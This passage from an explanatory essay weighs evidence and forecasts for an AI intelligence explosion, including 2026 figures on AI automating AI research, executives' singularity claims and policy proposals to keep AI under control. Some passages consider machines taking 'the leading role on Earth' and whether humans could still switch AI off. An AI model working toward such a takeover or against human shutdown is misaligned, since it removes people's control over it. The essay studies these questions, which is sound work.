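The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the same paper also lists estimates of ten times and 2.5 times. If nothing else changes, the threshold would be about 7% at ten times, which the loop has already passed, and about 18% at 2.5 times. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold further. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

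None of this contradicts the higher estimates of r, which describe what would happen after full automation. An AI that helps with half of a project can still spend much of its time waiting for people to finish the other half.

### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so adding researchers without adding chips would leave many of them waiting. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The paper they co-wrote with Cunningham calls these findings inconclusive.

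AI may also help with only part of the research. If training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only the first, progress will be rapid for a while, but the total cost will only halve even if the first stage becomes free. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". Someone who extrapolated from the curve during a spurt would predict a singularity, just as von Foerster's team did from population growth.

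They also think that, in the near future, AI is more likely to accelerate at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, than at all tasks. Chalmers had allowed for this by separating the ability that improves itself from the abilities we care about. He suggested that programming ability might explode without other abilities following unless something connects them, and he thought such a connection more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

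A machine that proved theorems at superhuman speed but couldn't manage a hospital might not take over the leading role on Earth. But it might discover how to learn new jobs from very few examples, and it could then quickly overcome that limitation.

### The evidence from 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work. Anthropic used its own models to help rate the AI's contribution.

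A rise from 1% to 26% in AI's share of the work does not mean a similar rise in speed. Suppose the percentages refer to working time, and AI's share now takes no time. If people do the remaining 74% as slowly as before, research goes only about 35% faster. At 90% it would go ten times faster, and at 99% a hundred times. The share could therefore climb for years with little effect on the pace, and then the last few percent could increase it enormously, though they may also be the hardest to automate.

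OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. The company calls this an "automated research intern" and says that people still set its research priorities.

Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at those decisions too. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on choices about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

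METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which makes further progress hard to measure. The time horizon also doesn't directly measure how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from more people and chips.

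These figures allow two readings, which CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes. Some observers see the beginning of Good's loop, while others see ordinary tools, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. The spreadsheet comparison no longer fits very well, since AI systems can now choose the next experiment, but a system that can do this may still be unable to sustain its own improvement.

Chan and his co-authors call their evidence preliminary. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, describes their warning that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. It adds that those who work for AI companies signed in a personal capacity.

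### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some of the people who run AI companies say that the wait is over. In January 2026, Elon Musk posted that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer reports. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman later said that we had reached it, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

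Altman, Hassabis and Musk may not all mean the same event. The article describes Altman's singularity as the point where people can no longer keep up with how fast AI improves itself. This is closest to the claim about a horizon, and it may already be true for many people. If Altman means Good's explosion, the calculation by Cunningham's group is evidence against his claim, though not decisive. Hassabis made a weaker claim, since "foothills" implies that most of the progress is still ahead. Musk gave a date in his post but didn't say what would happen then.

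Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises the AI industry, complains that none of these executives has defined "singularity". He says that technology hasn't accelerated beyond human control, because we could still switch it off. He mentions companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. He doubts that there will be a single moment that later generations will call the singularity, and doesn't expect one this decade.

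Nick Bostrom thinks we may be unable to tell when the singularity happens. He compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller who crosses the event horizon can never return but notices nothing unusual at the time. If he is right, the normality of life today is no evidence that we haven't crossed. Yet Bostrom doesn't claim that we have. He sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and says that current AI can't keep learning as it works, like a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

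Marcus's test is the more useful of the two because people can check it. But a country might pass it every year and still be unwilling to switch its machines off when it needed to. Marcus says greed is the main reason we leave the machines running, though competition alone was enough to keep the supermarkets' AIs on.

### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree by decades about AI, but they are often answering different questions.

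| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | AI as intelligent as an average human | More likely than not before 2100 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2016 | Human-level AI | 50% chance within 40 years |
| Experts, August 2025 | Effective computing power grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% chance |
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | The same event | 8% chance |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without human help, by the end of 2028 | 60% chance |

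Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of prediction. Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. Katja Grace and her colleagues carried out the 2016 survey, which Thorstad reports. The last three rows come from Cunningham and colleagues.

Someone could accept both Clark's 60% and the experts' 20%, because an AI that could build its successor might do it no faster than people do, or at a higher cost, or its makers might choose not to let it. Suppose that such an AI, if it came by the end of 2028, would have a one-in-three chance of tripling the pace by the end of 2029, and that nothing else would triple it. Then a 60% chance of the AI arriving gives a 20% chance of the pace tripling. To reach the superforecasters' 8%, the one-in-three chance would have to fall to about one in seven or eight, so it is harder to agree with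 both Clark and the superforecasters.

The forecasts also differ in when they were made and who made them. Clark made his nine months after the others, when he had seen more AI-written research, and he co-founded a company that is trying to automate such research. Thorstad notes that answers in the 2016 survey also changed somewhat with the wording of the question about human-level AI.

A forecast of human-level AI also doesn't give a date for the singularity by itself. If r is well above 1, the singularity might follow a year or two later, but if r is below 1, it might not follow at all. Two people who agree that human-level AI will arrive in 2035 could therefore disagree by centuries about when machines will far surpass us.

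### If the machines come first

The date affects who succeeds us because the candidates are developing at different speeds. A new AI model takes months to build. An embryo chosen this year takes eighteen years to become an adult, brain implants move a cursor about as fast as a hand does, and nobody has convincingly emulated a fly. If AI starts to improve itself before people can greatly improve themselves, machines will probably be the first minds far beyond ours. They would then be best placed to lead, and any modified humans who came later would need their permission or help.

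This argument assumes that AI won't speed up human modification enough to close the gap. AI could help design implants or interpret brain signals, but Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to bodies at least as strongly as to computers. Suppose a safe implant that greatly improved thinking would take twenty years to develop, eight for design and twelve for monitoring patients. If AI cut the design time to a week, people would still wait twelve years.

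Emulation would gain more, because much of its cost comes from checking how software has traced the nerve fibres, digital work that AI may soon do well. So if AI helps any human candidate catch up, it may be emulation, even though it is the candidate most in doubt as to whether the result would be the same person.

The argument also assumes that people won't slow AI down. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop ways to do so, such as a speed limit on the growth of AI's abilities and agreements between countries to pace progress. They also want independent auditors inside AI companies. Their aim is to keep AI under control, and they don't propose waiting for modified humans. If self-improving AI were 5 years away and effective human modification were 30, waiting for modification would mean delaying AI by 25 years. A ban on all advanced AI might slow modification too. A limit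 only on AI that does AI research could still let researchers use medical AI to develop modifications.

Finally, it assumes that coming first gives a lasting advantage. If the first self-improving machines excelled only at mathematics and programming, people might stay in charge for decades while changing themselves. Machines that stayed obedient might also help their owners catch up.

Even if modified humans came first, machines might overtake them. Chalmers suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core will be "at best a first stage" of an intelligence explosion, because living tissue is slow and the brain's design may limit what anyone can add to it. Modified humans might also speed up the arrival of machine successors, since people who had made themselves better at research would be better at building AI.
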